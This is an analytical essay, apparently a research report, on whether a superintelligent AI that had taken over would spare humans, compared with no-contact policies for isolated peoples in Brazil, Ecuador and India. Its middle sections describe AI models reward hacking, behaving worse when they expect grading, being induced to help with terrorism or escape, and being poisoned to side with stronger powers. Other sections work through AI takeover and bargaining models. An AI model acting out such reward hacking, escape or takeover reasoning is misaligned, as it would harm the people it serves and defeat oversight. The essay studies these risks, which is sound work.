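Soares and Yudkowsky answer Christiano's argument more directly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. Suppose an AI has picked up millions of preferences from its surroundings, and one of them is for free people to get what they want. Soares and Yudkowsky think the AI is much more likely to have a fragment of human values, distorted by everything else it wants, than to have all human values at a very low weight. If it did have all of them at a low weight, it would satisfy its larger goals and then use a small share of its resources to help people as a good friend would.

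They list several outcomes that might follow. The AI might grant every wish within a fixed energy budget until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might govern people forever by the moral opinions of the 2020s. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might turn human minds into software and leave them to themselves, and whoever first masters the new environment would become dictator until the stars burn out. They offer these as illustrations, and expect that no AI will start down this path at all.

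The point about distortion is a good objection to Christiano's argument, which assumes that an AI has many independent drives. His probability argument needs only one of them to be a drive to be kind, but that drive has to persist and remain recognisably kind after interacting with the others.

The insects, however, are a poor stand-in for humanity. Unlike screwworms, humans can say what they object to, and an AI that gave any weight to objections would have no trouble understanding them. The Brazilian officials who sought contact with isolated peoples are a better example for Soares and Yudkowsky, because they wanted those peoples to live but also wanted to bring them into national life.

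Soares and Yudkowsky think someone might avoid having to list every human value correctly by building an AI that aims to do whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they say this problem is solvable in principle but call solving it with present methods a pipe dream.

### What no-contact would ask of an AI

Caring slightly about a people could take several forms. Someone who wants them to exist can be satisfied with a few of them in an enclosure, while someone who wants them to do well may enter their land with medicine, a school or a religion. A no-contact policy needs a third form, respect for what the people themselves want, and it must be strong enough to keep an outsider away even when he believes he could improve their lives by going in. Evidence that an AI cared a little about humans would therefore be weak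 evidence that it would leave them alone, since it would be equally consistent with the AI keeping them in a comfortable zoo.

In one way, though, a no-contact policy requires less than Soares's objections suggest. Most of his puzzles concern how to fulfil preferences, such as whose wishes count and whether the baby grows up. An agency that keeps out doesn't have to solve them, so its task is simpler and there are fewer ways to get it wrong. FUNAI has no theory of what the people of Massaco would want if they were wiser. It treats their avoidance of outsiders as a refusal and tries to keep everyone else away. Christiano made the related point that attempts to respect someone's preferences often involve autonomy and self-determination.

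Leaving people alone is simple in Brazil partly because isolated peoples live apart and support themselves. After a takeover, humans would share a planet with the AI, and probably power grids and supply chains too. Before the AI could leave humans alone, it would have to decide how much of this belonged to them and whether to keep running the parts they depended on. An AI that gave humans a trillionth of its concern would have its own views on those questions, so some of the difficulties Soares raised would return.

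Someone in a later discussion of the exchange argued that people have learned to care for one another reasonably well because those who were cared for badly could complain and sometimes force a change. Humans could complain to a superintelligence but couldn't force it to change. It would have to care for them in the right way without that pressure, or want to hear their complaints.

### What training does to small traits

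In 2023 Christiano and Soares could only guess how training affects a trait that nobody is trying to instill. Researchers have since started to measure this in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the process obeys the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

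Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

Here *T* is the average level of a trait across the model's answers, *s* is the amount of it in one answer, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The last term is zero for any trait an observer can read off the answer. So the trait spreads if the answers that show it gain probability on average, and shrinks if they lose it, even when the grader doesn't score the trait.

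They first checked this in a toy system with 8,192 pairs of prompts and answers, where reward depended on a hidden quality. A trait that was positively correlated with that quality became more common, although it earned no reward itself, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer. Then they trained a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned reward. After 100 updates, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test, because agreeing with the user had often produced the right answer in training.

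The equation gives a way to examine Christiano's claim about selection. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers show some kindness, and that a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by *m* on average. Then

Δ*T* = *p*(*m* − 1)

and after *k* such steps the share is *pm*^*k*. How fast kindness shrinks in relative terms depends on *m* and not on how rare it was to begin with. If *m* is 0.999, ten thousand steps cut it to about a 22,000th of its starting level. So a trait isn't safe just because it is small. It is safe if it costs almost no reward, which keeps *m* very close to 1. A motive worth a trillionth of an AI's resources would probably meet this condition, because it would tip a decision only when the alternatives were almost equally good. Kindness that never appears in a sampled answer also escapes the grader, although then nothing in training maintains it either.

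Selection among whole agents is weaker still. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the copies of a model as a lineage that grows or dies out depending on whether its actions earn reward. If people reward only finished tasks, a lineage whose copies all put something else first leaves no descendants. But on the same assumptions, a lineage that puts kindness ahead of the task once in a billion times loses only about a billionth of its growth per generation. These calculations mostly favour Christiano, but also support his concession, since a kindness that regularly reduces reward disappears quickly.

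A larger group, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is working on the same problem. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training pipelines. They hope measurement will give people a shared basis for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject, such as the one between Christiano and Soares.

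Training might favour traits such as an interest in pleasing the grader. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, proposes that this becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. In its toy model, even a very rare tendency to think about reward comes to dominate if the tasks are diverse enough.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI looked for the tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a training run that had no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This may not be true of all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

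Reward-seeking weakens one of Christiano's arguments. He thought an AI was more likely to be kind because developers select models to appear kind. But a model that is kind in order to please a grader would lose that reason after a takeover, when nobody would be grading it.

In an August 2026 Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view. Rewarding bad conduct had made the model behave badly only in situations like the training. Christiano's concession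 may therefore need a qualification, since an AI can stop being kind in one setting and stay kind in another.

Developers can also select for kindness on purpose. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to strengthen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* lists concern for human well-being among the traits, and reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks for things like deception, flattery and health advice, even though such conversations were only a small share of its training. Training on health conversations alone improved its scores outside health, and later attempts to train it into harmful behaviour had less effect than on the ordinary model. This is decent evidence that good conduct can spread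 beyond the cases developers train on, as Christiano's argument requires, but the benchmarks do not cover how a model would treat people who had no power over it.

### A model that sided with the stronger civilisation

An experiment from November 2026 directly tested attitudes to strong and weak civilisations. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find small sets of ordinary-looking training data that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the data wouldn't expect. One of the eight behaviours they targeted was siding with a far more advanced civilisation against humanity, which they named after the Trisolarans, the advanced civilisation in the *Three-Body* novels.

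They measured it with 75 questions. Of these, 59 were plain dilemmas, such as whether a civilisation has to earn its survival. Another 12 described a scene, such as a council deciding whether to resist, and the last four were forced choices. A second AI model scored each answer from 0, for no tilt towards the stronger side, to 1, for a clear commitment to it. The tested model, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, averaged less than 0.06 before the extra training.

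Each dataset contained about 150 examples, and the search methods avoided words like "alien", "invasion" and "humanity". The most elaborate method evolved descriptions of datasets over 40 generations, keeping the most successful. Its datasets raised the average score to between 0.16 and 0.22, according to a different judge whose scores correlated closely with the first one's. Across all eight behaviours, Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 datasets that worked, and 72% of them had the same effect on five other models with up to 14 billion parameters. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample could name a behaviour that the data would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

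The change is real but small, and it is also unstable. When Ye and colleagues retested datasets from a later, extended collection, about a third missed a strict threshold for their target behaviour.

Most of the questions put humanity on the weaker side and ask for the model's opinion. If the model answers that the weak should make way for the strong, the same principle would also excuse an AI for displacing humans. Five put humanity on the stronger side or ask whether the same principle should hold in both directions. One asks whether a far more advanced humanity could justly take a weaker species' world in order to survive. Another asks what humans would owe a civilisation as far below them as a greater one is above them, which is close to the question Brazil faced. The score averages all 75 questions, so it doesn't show how the model answered these five.

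The low starting score is only mildly reassuring. An evenly balanced answer also scores 0, so the model may have been neutral rather than defending the weak. The more worrying result is that 150 harmless-looking examples could shift its answers at all. If an AI's regard for weaker parties is that easy to disturb, its developers could damage that regard by accident and not notice.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

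The mathematics is the part that applies best to a superintelligence. The Price equation is an identity, true of a model of any size, provided that training only reweights answers the model could already give. It implies that kindness lasts if it barely lowers reward and fades if it lowers reward a lot. But predicting which will happen requires the covariance between kindness and reward, which nobody can measure for a training run that hasn't happened. A superintelligence's training would probably include long competitive tasks where consideration for others gets in the way.

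The behavioural findings apply less well to a superintelligent AI. Ye and colleagues tested small models on single questions, and a model gives up nothing by stating an opinion about an imaginary council. Slight caring, by contrast, is about what an agent does with its own resources when no one can stop it. The evidence from o3 and Claude comes from much more capable systems, but they were still working under human supervision.

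Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI's good behaviour today is weak evidence that it cares about humans. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they write that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because many motives produce nice behaviour when an AI has few options. A superintelligence could choose among futures that no test offered it. They also doubt that a small preference for free people getting what they want would survive an AI reflecting on its goals and modifying itself.

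This argument is right that the tests cover little, but it applies to bad results as well as good ones. A small model's questionnaire answer that humanity should yield does not prove that a superintelligence would push humanity aside. Today's models are still better evidence than the analogy with evolution that both sides relied on in 2023, because a superintelligence may well be developed from systems like them. They at least show that training on human text and human approval can produce considerate behaviour that extends to new situations, so a near-zero probability that a superintelligence would care even slightly about humans looks even harder to defend.

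An experiment by Qi and colleagues gives reason for caution about trusting such behaviour. The version of Claude they trained was decent in ordinary conversation but ruthless when it expected to be graded. A takeover would resemble neither situation, and the experiment doesn't show which way the model would behave in one.

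## Ecuador: human-rights law and the oil under an isolated people's land

A government may leave an isolated people alone because the law requires it, even if its officials do not care about them. If so, law might also restrain an AI that had no concern for humans. Ecuador is a hard test of this idea because its isolated peoples live close to some of its most productive oil wells.

### The law on uncontacted peoples

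The main treaty is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Adopted in 1989, it gives Indigenous peoples the right to set their own priorities for development and obliges governments to consult them about projects that affect them. It binds only the roughly two dozen states that have ratified it, most in Latin America. Ecuador has ratified it, but India has not and instead protects the Sentinelese through a domestic ban on contact.

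There are also two declarations, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples of 2007 and the American Declaration, which the Organization of American States adopted in 2016. An article of the American Declaration gives isolated peoples the right to stay isolated and to live freely according to their own cultures. But governments only vote for a declaration and do not ratify it, so it doesn't bind them as a treaty does. The UN human rights office's 2012 guidelines, which recommend closing isolated peoples' land to all outsiders and restricting activity in a buffer around it, aren't binding either. States can therefore most easily ignore the texts that cover isolated peoples in the most detail.

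The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has partly closed this gap. It hears cases under the American Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty, against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The American Convention protects property only in general terms, so the court uses Convention 169, the two declarations and the state's own laws to interpret that protection for Indigenous peoples. A non-binding declaration can therefore shape an order that a state must obey. The court first applied this method to isolated peoples in *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane Vs. Ecuador* (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, 2024).

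Survival International takes the strict view that international law prohibits all outside activity on an uncontacted people's land, since nobody can safely ask them for consent. The court came close to this view. It held that a state must treat the people's isolation as their decision and apply the precautionary principle, which means acting to prevent serious or irreversible harm (here, contact itself) even when the science is uncertain. Inside the people's territory, a state may make exceptions only through clear legislation, and only to protect them better or to deal with an emergency, which rules out oil wells. Elsewhere, the court asks for precautions in proportion to a project's likely effect on the people, so the location of the boundary determines which rule applies.

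### The Tagaeri and Taromenane

The Waorani of the Ecuadorian Amazon had no contact with outsiders until the 1950s. They then split into several groups, and the Tagaeri and Taromenane chose to remain isolated. These two groups live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and move through the forest in cycles, partly inside Yasuní National Park. In 1999 the government declared some of their land a zone permanently closed to extraction. The decree gave officials 120 days to draw the boundary, but they did not finish until 2007, when they also added a ten-kilometre buffer. After a national vote in 2018, the government enlarged the zone to 8,185 square kilometres.

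The zone did not keep its inhabitants safe. The court's official summary describes three attacks, at least two of them by other Waorani. In May 2003, nine Waorani killed between 12 and 26 Taromenane, including children. In April 2006, attackers killed an unknown number more, and early reports linked those deaths to illegal logging. In March 2013, Taromenane speared a Waorani couple, Ompore and Buganey. Officials visited the area and heard warnings of revenge, but took no concrete action. Twenty-five days after the couple died, their relatives killed between 30 and 50 isolated people and abducted two sisters, aged about six and two. An Ecuadorian court convicted ten of the attackers of homicide in 2019 and, after meetings with Waorani authorities, sentenced them to community work.

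The oil lies mostly to the north, in three fields that make up Block 43. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave it in the ground if other countries helped make up the lost income. They did not, and in 2013 the government dropped the plan. The National Assembly then declared drilling in the park to be in the national interest, but kept the protected zone off limits. Block 43 now has 247 wells, and its newest and most productive field is the one closest to the buffer. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) cites a 2024 report in which the government noted signs of the isolated groups south of the block and acknowledged that the oil operations threatened their survival.

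Yasunidos, an Ecuadorian campaign group, asked for a referendum on Block 43. The electoral council rejected the request and later admitted irregularities in how it had done so. The Constitutional Court eventually allowed the vote, and on 20 August 2023, 58.95% of voters chose to keep the block's oil in the ground indefinitely. The state had a year to close the block.

### The judgment and what followed

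The Inter-American Court decided the case in September 2024 and announced its ruling on 13 March 2025 (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). The judges accepted the design of the zone as an effective safeguard in principle but objected to how Ecuador had run it. Officials had taken eight years to draw the boundary, approved drilling without considering sightings of isolated people, and failed to keep loggers out. Officials had also known that the 2013 attack was coming and had not prevented it. Ecuador had no effective procedure for challenging the boundary in court. Three of the seven judges dissented from at least part of the ruling.

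The court issued 18 orders. The most important gave Ecuador one year to implement the referendum result and prohibit oil production in Block 43, with a plan to gradually remove the oil infrastructure inside the buffer. Another gave Ecuador six months to set up a technical commission, with Waorani members, that would report every two years on sightings outside the zone and recommend enlarging the zone where necessary.

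Ecuador missed both deadlines. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch reported that the commission did not exist and that Block 43 had produced an average of 1.2 million barrels a month throughout 2025, or roughly 39,500 a day. On 5 September 2026 the block produced 39,852 barrels, according to Infobae's *Una falla en un fusible paralizó 161 pozos* (2026), so output had not fallen even though the block's "progressive closure" was officially under way. Output dropped to 14,959 barrels the next day, but only because a faulty fuse had shut down 161 wells, which the state oil company then began reopening. Later that month, Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador's Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) described Waorani marching through the town of Puyo in protest.

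Ecuador's electoral tribunal fined two members of Yasunidos $9,000 each over the accounts of the referendum campaign. ABC Color's *Ecologistas de Ecuador irán a instancias internacionales tras multa* (2026) reports the group's claim that the dispute was over a 39-cent bank charge entered under the wrong heading. The group also says the tribunal has penalised seven of the nine organisations that campaigned for the vote.

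Ecuador has delayed this long before. In 2012 the same court ruled for the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, on whose land the state had granted an oil concession without consulting them. Swissinfo's *Indígenas denuncian incumplimiento de Ecuador a fallo de CorteIDH* reports that, fourteen years later, their lawyers say Ecuador still hasn't passed the consultation law the court ordered or cleared about a tonne and a half of explosives left over from oil exploration. On 25 September 2026 the court finished hearing a case against Peru about the Mashco Piro, and Actualidad Ambiental's *Corte IDH podría ordenar cese de actividades extractivas para proteger a indígenas* (2026) says it could order an end to extraction on their land.

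### Why the law had any hold

The law had some effect. The government kept the protected zone closed to oil companies even when it opened the rest of the park. It told the court that in 2020 it had suspended work on two other blocks because isolated people might be present. In 2019, sixteen Waorani communities sued over Block 22, which covers about 180,000 hectares of their land, and a provincial court cancelled the auction of drilling rights. The lawsuit held up the auction for years, though the communities' leaders now complain that the state has put the block back into its plans, according to Infobae's *Antiguo pleito petrolero resurge en la Amazonía ecuatoriana* (2026). The law seems to have worked better at stopping new drilling than at closing wells that already brought in money, such as those in Block 43, which produces nearly 9% of the country's oil.

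Ecuador had reasons to obey the court even though the court has no police. It had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and openly defying the court would somewhat damage its standing with other governments. Its leaders have to win elections, and most voters wanted the oil left in the ground. Its own citizens could also take it to court. Three Ecuadorians filed the original petition in May 2006, days after the second attack, and the national Indigenous federation and Yasunidos later joined them. In November 2025 environmental campaigners sued again to make the government comply.

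The isolated peoples took no part in any of this. A people that has come out of isolation can go to court for itself, as the Panará did when they won damages in Brazil, but an uncontacted people has to rely on others already within the state's legal system. The court recognised this when it told Ecuador to let a wide range of people bring cases on behalf of isolated peoples.

Unlike Ecuador, an AI that had taken over would answer to no court, face no elections and have no foreign governments to impress. Humans could still file lawsuits, but a ruling would matter only if the AI chose to obey it. To be in the position of the Tagaeri and Taromenane, humans would need somebody inside the AIs' own system who wanted to uphold humans' rights. Some people think the AIs would have selfish reasons to want this.

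### The case that AIs would keep human rights in place

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, argues that AIs with goals of their own would probably rather bargain with humans than fight them, because fighting is wasteful. The standard economic model of war shows why. Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth *V*, the AIs would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the AIs *c* and the humans *h*. Then both sides do better under a settlement than in a war if the humans' share *x* satisfies

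(1 − *p*)*V* − *h* < *x* < (1 − *p*)*V* + *c*

Some share always falls in this range, so rational parties should be able to find a deal unless they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises, or are fighting over something they can't divide. Barnett doesn't think a deal is guaranteed. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if AI transforms the economy this century.

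By the same formula, the deal might be worth little to humans. After a takeover, *p* is close to 1, so the most humans could get is about *c*, which is what the AIs would lose by crushing people they had already defeated. That loss would shrink as the AIs grew stronger, and they could renegotiate whenever they liked.

The argument from a shared legal order is meant to show that *c* is larger. After a takeover there might be many AIs with different goals, and they would need rules about who owns what and which agreements count. Human law already has such rules. If some AIs seized what humans owned, the others would have to wonder whether they were next, so they might defend human property to protect their own. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in 2009, comparing humans to retired people. Workers could take everything pensioners own, but doing so would damage laws the workers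 themselves depend on.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a related argument in their 2024 paper "AI Rights for Human Safety". They think that humans and powerful AIs are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose that humans let AIs own property, make contracts and sue over injuries. Trade would then bring both sides a continuing income, which an attack would end.

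A simple calculation shows how this could change an AI's decision. If trade with humans earns it one unit a year, and it values each year at 95% of the year before, then peace is worth

1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units

An attack is worthwhile for the AI only if it would gain more than 20 units after subtracting its losses from fighting. Salib and Goldstein add that trade could stay worthwhile even if AIs became better than humans at everything, since each side can still specialise in what it does *relatively* well. This principle, comparative advantage, is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that human work would be worth more to the AIs than the land and energy that keep humans alive. If the AIs could use that land and energy to build more AIs, they might gain more by ending the trade.

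Salib and Goldstein also mainly propose what humans should do while they still make the law. Their proposal could make a takeover less likely, but AIs that had already taken over would not need humans to grant them rights.

### Rights for some and not for others

AIs could avoid most of the harm of lawlessness by respecting one another's rights and ignoring those of humans. Colonial states did much the same. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Native American tribes could occupy their land but could not sell valid title to private buyers. British law in Australia treated the land as if nobody had owned it, and the country's High Court rejected that doctrine only in 1992. These rules did not make settlers doubt their own title deeds, because settlers knew they were not among the people whose rights were being denied. AIs could distinguish between themselves and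 humans just as clearly.

Ecuador's Armadillo oil field is a smaller example from this century. Companies signed contracts in 2008 to explore it. The state suspended the work in January 2009, and two official reports later found evidence that isolated people were there. The state told the company to carry out an environmental audit that covered them, but the company refused because the field lay outside the protected zone and its buffer. The company could argue its case to a minister, which the isolated people could not do, and in April 2010 the minister agreed that it should be able to work there without interruption.

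Barnett's side can fairly reply that Indigenous peoples started outside colonial law, whereas humans would start inside the legal order as the owners of almost everything. AIs would have to break rules already in force, and every other owner would notice. But states have stripped people of rights they already had. Nazi Germany took citizenship from German Jews in 1935, and later their businesses and homes, while its courts kept enforcing ordinary contracts between other Germans.

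The legal-order argument is more persuasive if the AIs are unsure who would be excluded next. An older AI might soon be as badly outclassed by its successors as humans were by it, so it would have good reason to oppose a rule that lets the strong take from the weak. That reason would be a counterpart to the ties that constrained Ecuador, and it wouldn't require any sympathy for humans. But the argument would need many AIs, none of them dominant, with no easier way to reassure one another. A single AI in control would have no one to reassure, and a group of AIs wouldn't need to protect humans if its members could check one another's code and bind themselves to a treaty that covered only AIs.

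Even if AIs respected human property, that would protect people less than a no-contact policy does. Ecuador told the Inter-American Court that giving the isolated peoples ordinary title to their land would move it out of constitutional protection and into the property market, and the court accepted that title might leave them less safe. An owner can sell land, or lose it to unpaid debts or taxes. Humans dealing with far more capable AIs could lose everything through contracts they had freely signed, and property law would protect almost nothing for the many people who own little and live by their work.

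## North Sentinel Island: a ban enforced against trespassers

Ecuador has strong laws on isolated peoples, but its government often ignores those laws. India's rules about North Sentinel Island are older and simpler, and the police enforce them against private trespassers, but this enforcement does not restrain the government.

### The Sentinelese and the 1956 regulation

North Sentinel is a forested island about the size of Manhattan, in the Andaman chain of the Bay of Bengal. According to National Geographic, no visitor has mapped its interior or held a conversation with its inhabitants, and outsiders don't know what language they speak or what they call themselves. They spear fish in the lagoon, travel by dugout canoe and hunt with bows. Most estimates put their number between 50 and 200. The Ministry of Home Affairs once told parliament that the 2001 census had counted 39, but census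 officials could only have counted the people they saw.

India formally claimed the island in 1970, when a survey party landed at an isolated spot and left a stone tablet declaring the island part of India. Minority Rights Group points out that the Sentinelese still don't know of the claim.

*The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*, published in The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette that June, protects the Sentinelese. It lets the islands' chief commissioner declare a tribe's land a reserved area and bar outsiders from entering without a pass. The original penalty was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. The maximum for contacting the Sentinelese is now three years in prison, according to *Mykhailo Polyakov* (The Week, 2025).

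Reports differ on how far the ban extends out to sea. London Review of Books' *Travel Restrictions* gives five nautical miles, or just over nine kilometres, while an AFP report in Nukta gives five kilometres. The official notice that reserved the island in 1957 covers only the area within its coastline, so the government must have added the water later. Vajiram & Ravi's *Population*, a study page for civil service exams, defines the reserve as the whole island "along with 5 km coastal sea from high water mark", which appears to be the government's own wording. GKToday's *Measures for the protection of Sentinelese Tribe* has the same sentence. Five kilometres is therefore very probably right, and the larger figure may come from confusing kilometres with nautical miles.

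### From gifts to binoculars

Officials kept landing on the island for almost half a century after the regulation came into force. 24h's *Những lần bộ tộc biệt lập nhất thế giới tiếp xúc*, a Vietnamese summary of a chronology from the publisher Springer Nature, lists the visits. Anthropologists and administrators brought coconuts, pigs, red cloth and tools, and the islanders often shot arrows at them. In March 1974 an islander shot a film director, Prem Vaidya, then sat down in the shade and laughed. The crew still left meat, cloth and fruit.

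The islanders' response to visitors changed from year to year. In May 1986 nearly 100 of them came to take gifts, and in 1987 security men fired warning shots to disperse a crowd. Several visits in 1990 and 1991 were friendly. Then a member of one party stayed behind on the beach to watch the islanders, and one of their young men drew a knife and made a throat-cutting gesture. On the last gift-giving visit, in March 2005, 13 Sentinelese came out into neck-deep water to collect coconuts and bananas.

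India stopped its visits to North Sentinel even though the last ones had gone fairly well. Minority Rights Group links the end of the programme to violence elsewhere in the Andamans, where similar visits to the Jarawa people had led to several deaths. As in Brazil, officials seem to have learned from contact with other peoples.

They now call their approach "eyes-on and hands-off": they circle the island by boat and watch from a distance. M. Sasikumar of the Anthropological Survey of India, who helped draft a policy document on the Sentinelese, told The Hindu that only the islands' administration can make such a policy official. The administration chose to stop landing on the island and could presumably reverse that decision.

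### Fishermen, a missionary and a YouTuber

In 2006 the Sentinelese killed two fishermen who had drifted ashore. The Boston Globe's *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe's island* covers their deaths and that of John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary who went there deliberately in November 2018. Chau paid six settlers $400 to take him from Port Blair in a dinghy at night, and they changed course several times to avoid the coastguard. He died on his third attempt to land, according to Diena.lt's *Influenceriai taikosi į izoliuotas gentis*. The men who had taken him told police they saw islanders dragging his body along the beach.

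His death put the islanders in new danger. In National Geographic's *North Sentinelese people*, a specialist on the Andaman peoples worried that foreign pressure would lead India to send a party to recover the body, which could devastate the islanders.

Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old YouTuber from Arizona, first set out for the island in an inflatable kayak in October 2024, but hotel staff stopped him. He failed again in January 2025. On 29 March he left a beach on South Andaman around 1 a.m. in a motorised inflatable boat and reached North Sentinel at 10 a.m., according to police statements in The Week's *US man arrested for entering restricted North Sentinel Island in Andamans* (2025). He blew a whistle offshore for about an hour, but nobody came. He then landed for five minutes, left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, collected some sand and filmed himself. A fisherman saw him on the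 way back, and police arrested him two days later.

The investigators stayed off the island while they looked for anything else he might have left behind. ThePrint's *SIT inspects North Sentinel Island for any article left behind* describes them searching the shore through binoculars from a boat.

Polyakov faced up to five years in prison. He received a short jail sentence and a fine, though many reports say he got only a fine. Hahn's *Unkontaktierte Völker*, in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, reports that a court in Port Blair sentenced him in December to 25 days, which he had already spent in custody in April 2025 before getting bail. The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber leaves Andaman after serving sentence in North Sentinel Island breach* cites officials who confirm that he served a jail term, paid 15,000 rupees (about $160) and left for the United States in April. They say they let him go once he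 had paid. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?* adds that the authorities ordered him to leave India and hand over his recordings. He kept copies and posted the video on 22 May 2026.

He told IBTimes UK that he was vaccinated against flu and measles and had never meant to come into direct contact with anyone, but that is hard to reconcile with his whistling for an hour. He told Hahn that jail was "not bad" and the food was good. Glavred's *Турист тайком пробрался к дикарям и оставил им странный подарок*, which relays an interview from Newsweek, reports that he had expected a mild punishment and would do it again. Others may well copy him. Survival International is watching a dozen or more social media accounts that post about isolated peoples and together have over 40 million followers.

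Most breaches get far less attention. One Saturday in March, a police party circling the island found two men fishing from a dinghy 100 to 200 metres offshore. The officers told them to leave, and the men replied that they would go after their tea, according to Andaman Sheekha. Police later arrested them and released them on bail. Some fishermen say they enter the zone by mistake because nothing marks its edge, and The Wave Andaman's *Demand Raised for Warning Buoys Near North Sentinel Island* reports that they have asked for buoys.

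### Whom the ban restrains

Hardly any of India's well over a billion people need to care about the Sentinelese for the ban to work. A few officials and anthropologists cared enough to get a rule made. Since then, the police have had to be stronger than anyone likely to arrive by boat, and everyone else has only had to stay away, whether out of obedience or lack of interest. Hotel staff and a fisherman detected some of the trespassing. This is a more promising model for AI than universal sympathy because it doesn't require most AIs to care about humans.

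Enforcement is patchy. Chau got past the coastguard, and nobody stopped Polyakov until after he had landed. The ban works despite these failures because few people want to visit the island, and because one man spending five minutes on a beach usually does little damage, although a single infection could be catastrophic. The Sentinelese also help enforce the ban by shooting arrows at intruders, but humans would have no comparable defence against a superintelligent trespasser.

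The ban also restricts private persons much more than the state. The 1956 regulation lets the chief commissioner change a reserve's limits, make the final decision on what lies inside it, and allot reserved land to outsiders when he thinks it is in the public interest. The officials who brought the coconuts weren't breaking the rules. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), Manish Chandi, who has worked with the islands' tribes for decades, says they face threats from illegal fishing, huge development projects and misguided welfare policies. Police patrols can help reduce the fishing, but the government itself approves the projects and runs the welfare schemes. In Popular Science's *YouTuber arrested for approaching uncontacted tribe in India*, Survival International praises Polyakov's arrest but warns that the government's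 own plans for Great Nicobar would wipe out the isolated Shompen.

Enforcement therefore explains how a state's choice to spare a people can hold when many others in the country don't share it, but not why the state made that choice. Whether this kind of enforcement would be possible after an AI takeover depends on how many AIs hold power and whether they can control one another.

### One dominant AI

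If a single AI took over and worked through millions of copies of itself, the AI would be in India's position and the copies would be in the position of Indian citizens. If the AI wanted to spare humans, it could enforce a rule against harming them much better than the Andaman police enforce their ban, because it could build the rule into every copy and inspect each copy's plans.

The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that an AI might hold back from seizing all resources because it couldn't be sure of controlling the other AIs it would need to do so. A superintelligence might likewise lack full control over any agents it built to guard humans, though it would presumably be better at controlling them than anyone is now.

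This situation helps Christiano's case in one respect. A motive worth a billionth of the AI's resources would be outweighed in nearly every decision if every copy had to weigh it each time humans were in the way. With a ban, the motive has to outweigh the AI's other goals only once, when the AI makes the rule. After that, a small department could look after the humans, much as a few officials in Port Blair look after the Sentinelese, while the other copies obeyed the ban and pursued the AI's main goals.

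The North Sentinel ban gives a superintelligent AI no reason to make a similar rule to protect humans, and if it did make one, nobody could stop it from changing its mind. Its restraint would depend entirely on how much it cared about them and how much it wanted whatever they were using.

### Several AIs with an agreement

Now suppose that a few dozen AIs share power, and that some of them care slightly about humans. They agree that none of them will build where humans live, and that all of them will act against any that does. This is the closest counterpart to India's ban. An AI with no interest in humans would still keep the agreement if

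*df* > *b*

where *b* is what it would gain by breaking the agreement, *d* is the chance that the others would catch it, and *f* is what it would lose if they did. For Polyakov *b* was a video that nobody else had, and he guessed, correctly, that *f* would be small. The AIs could set a much higher penalty. They might also find *d* easier to raise than the Indian police do, because a factory complex or a fleet of rockets is harder to hide than a dinghy at night.

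The AIs that cared about humans could also pay the indifferent ones to keep off Earth. If an AI would lose very little by staying away, a small payment would be enough, so even a minority that cared only slightly could pay the rest.

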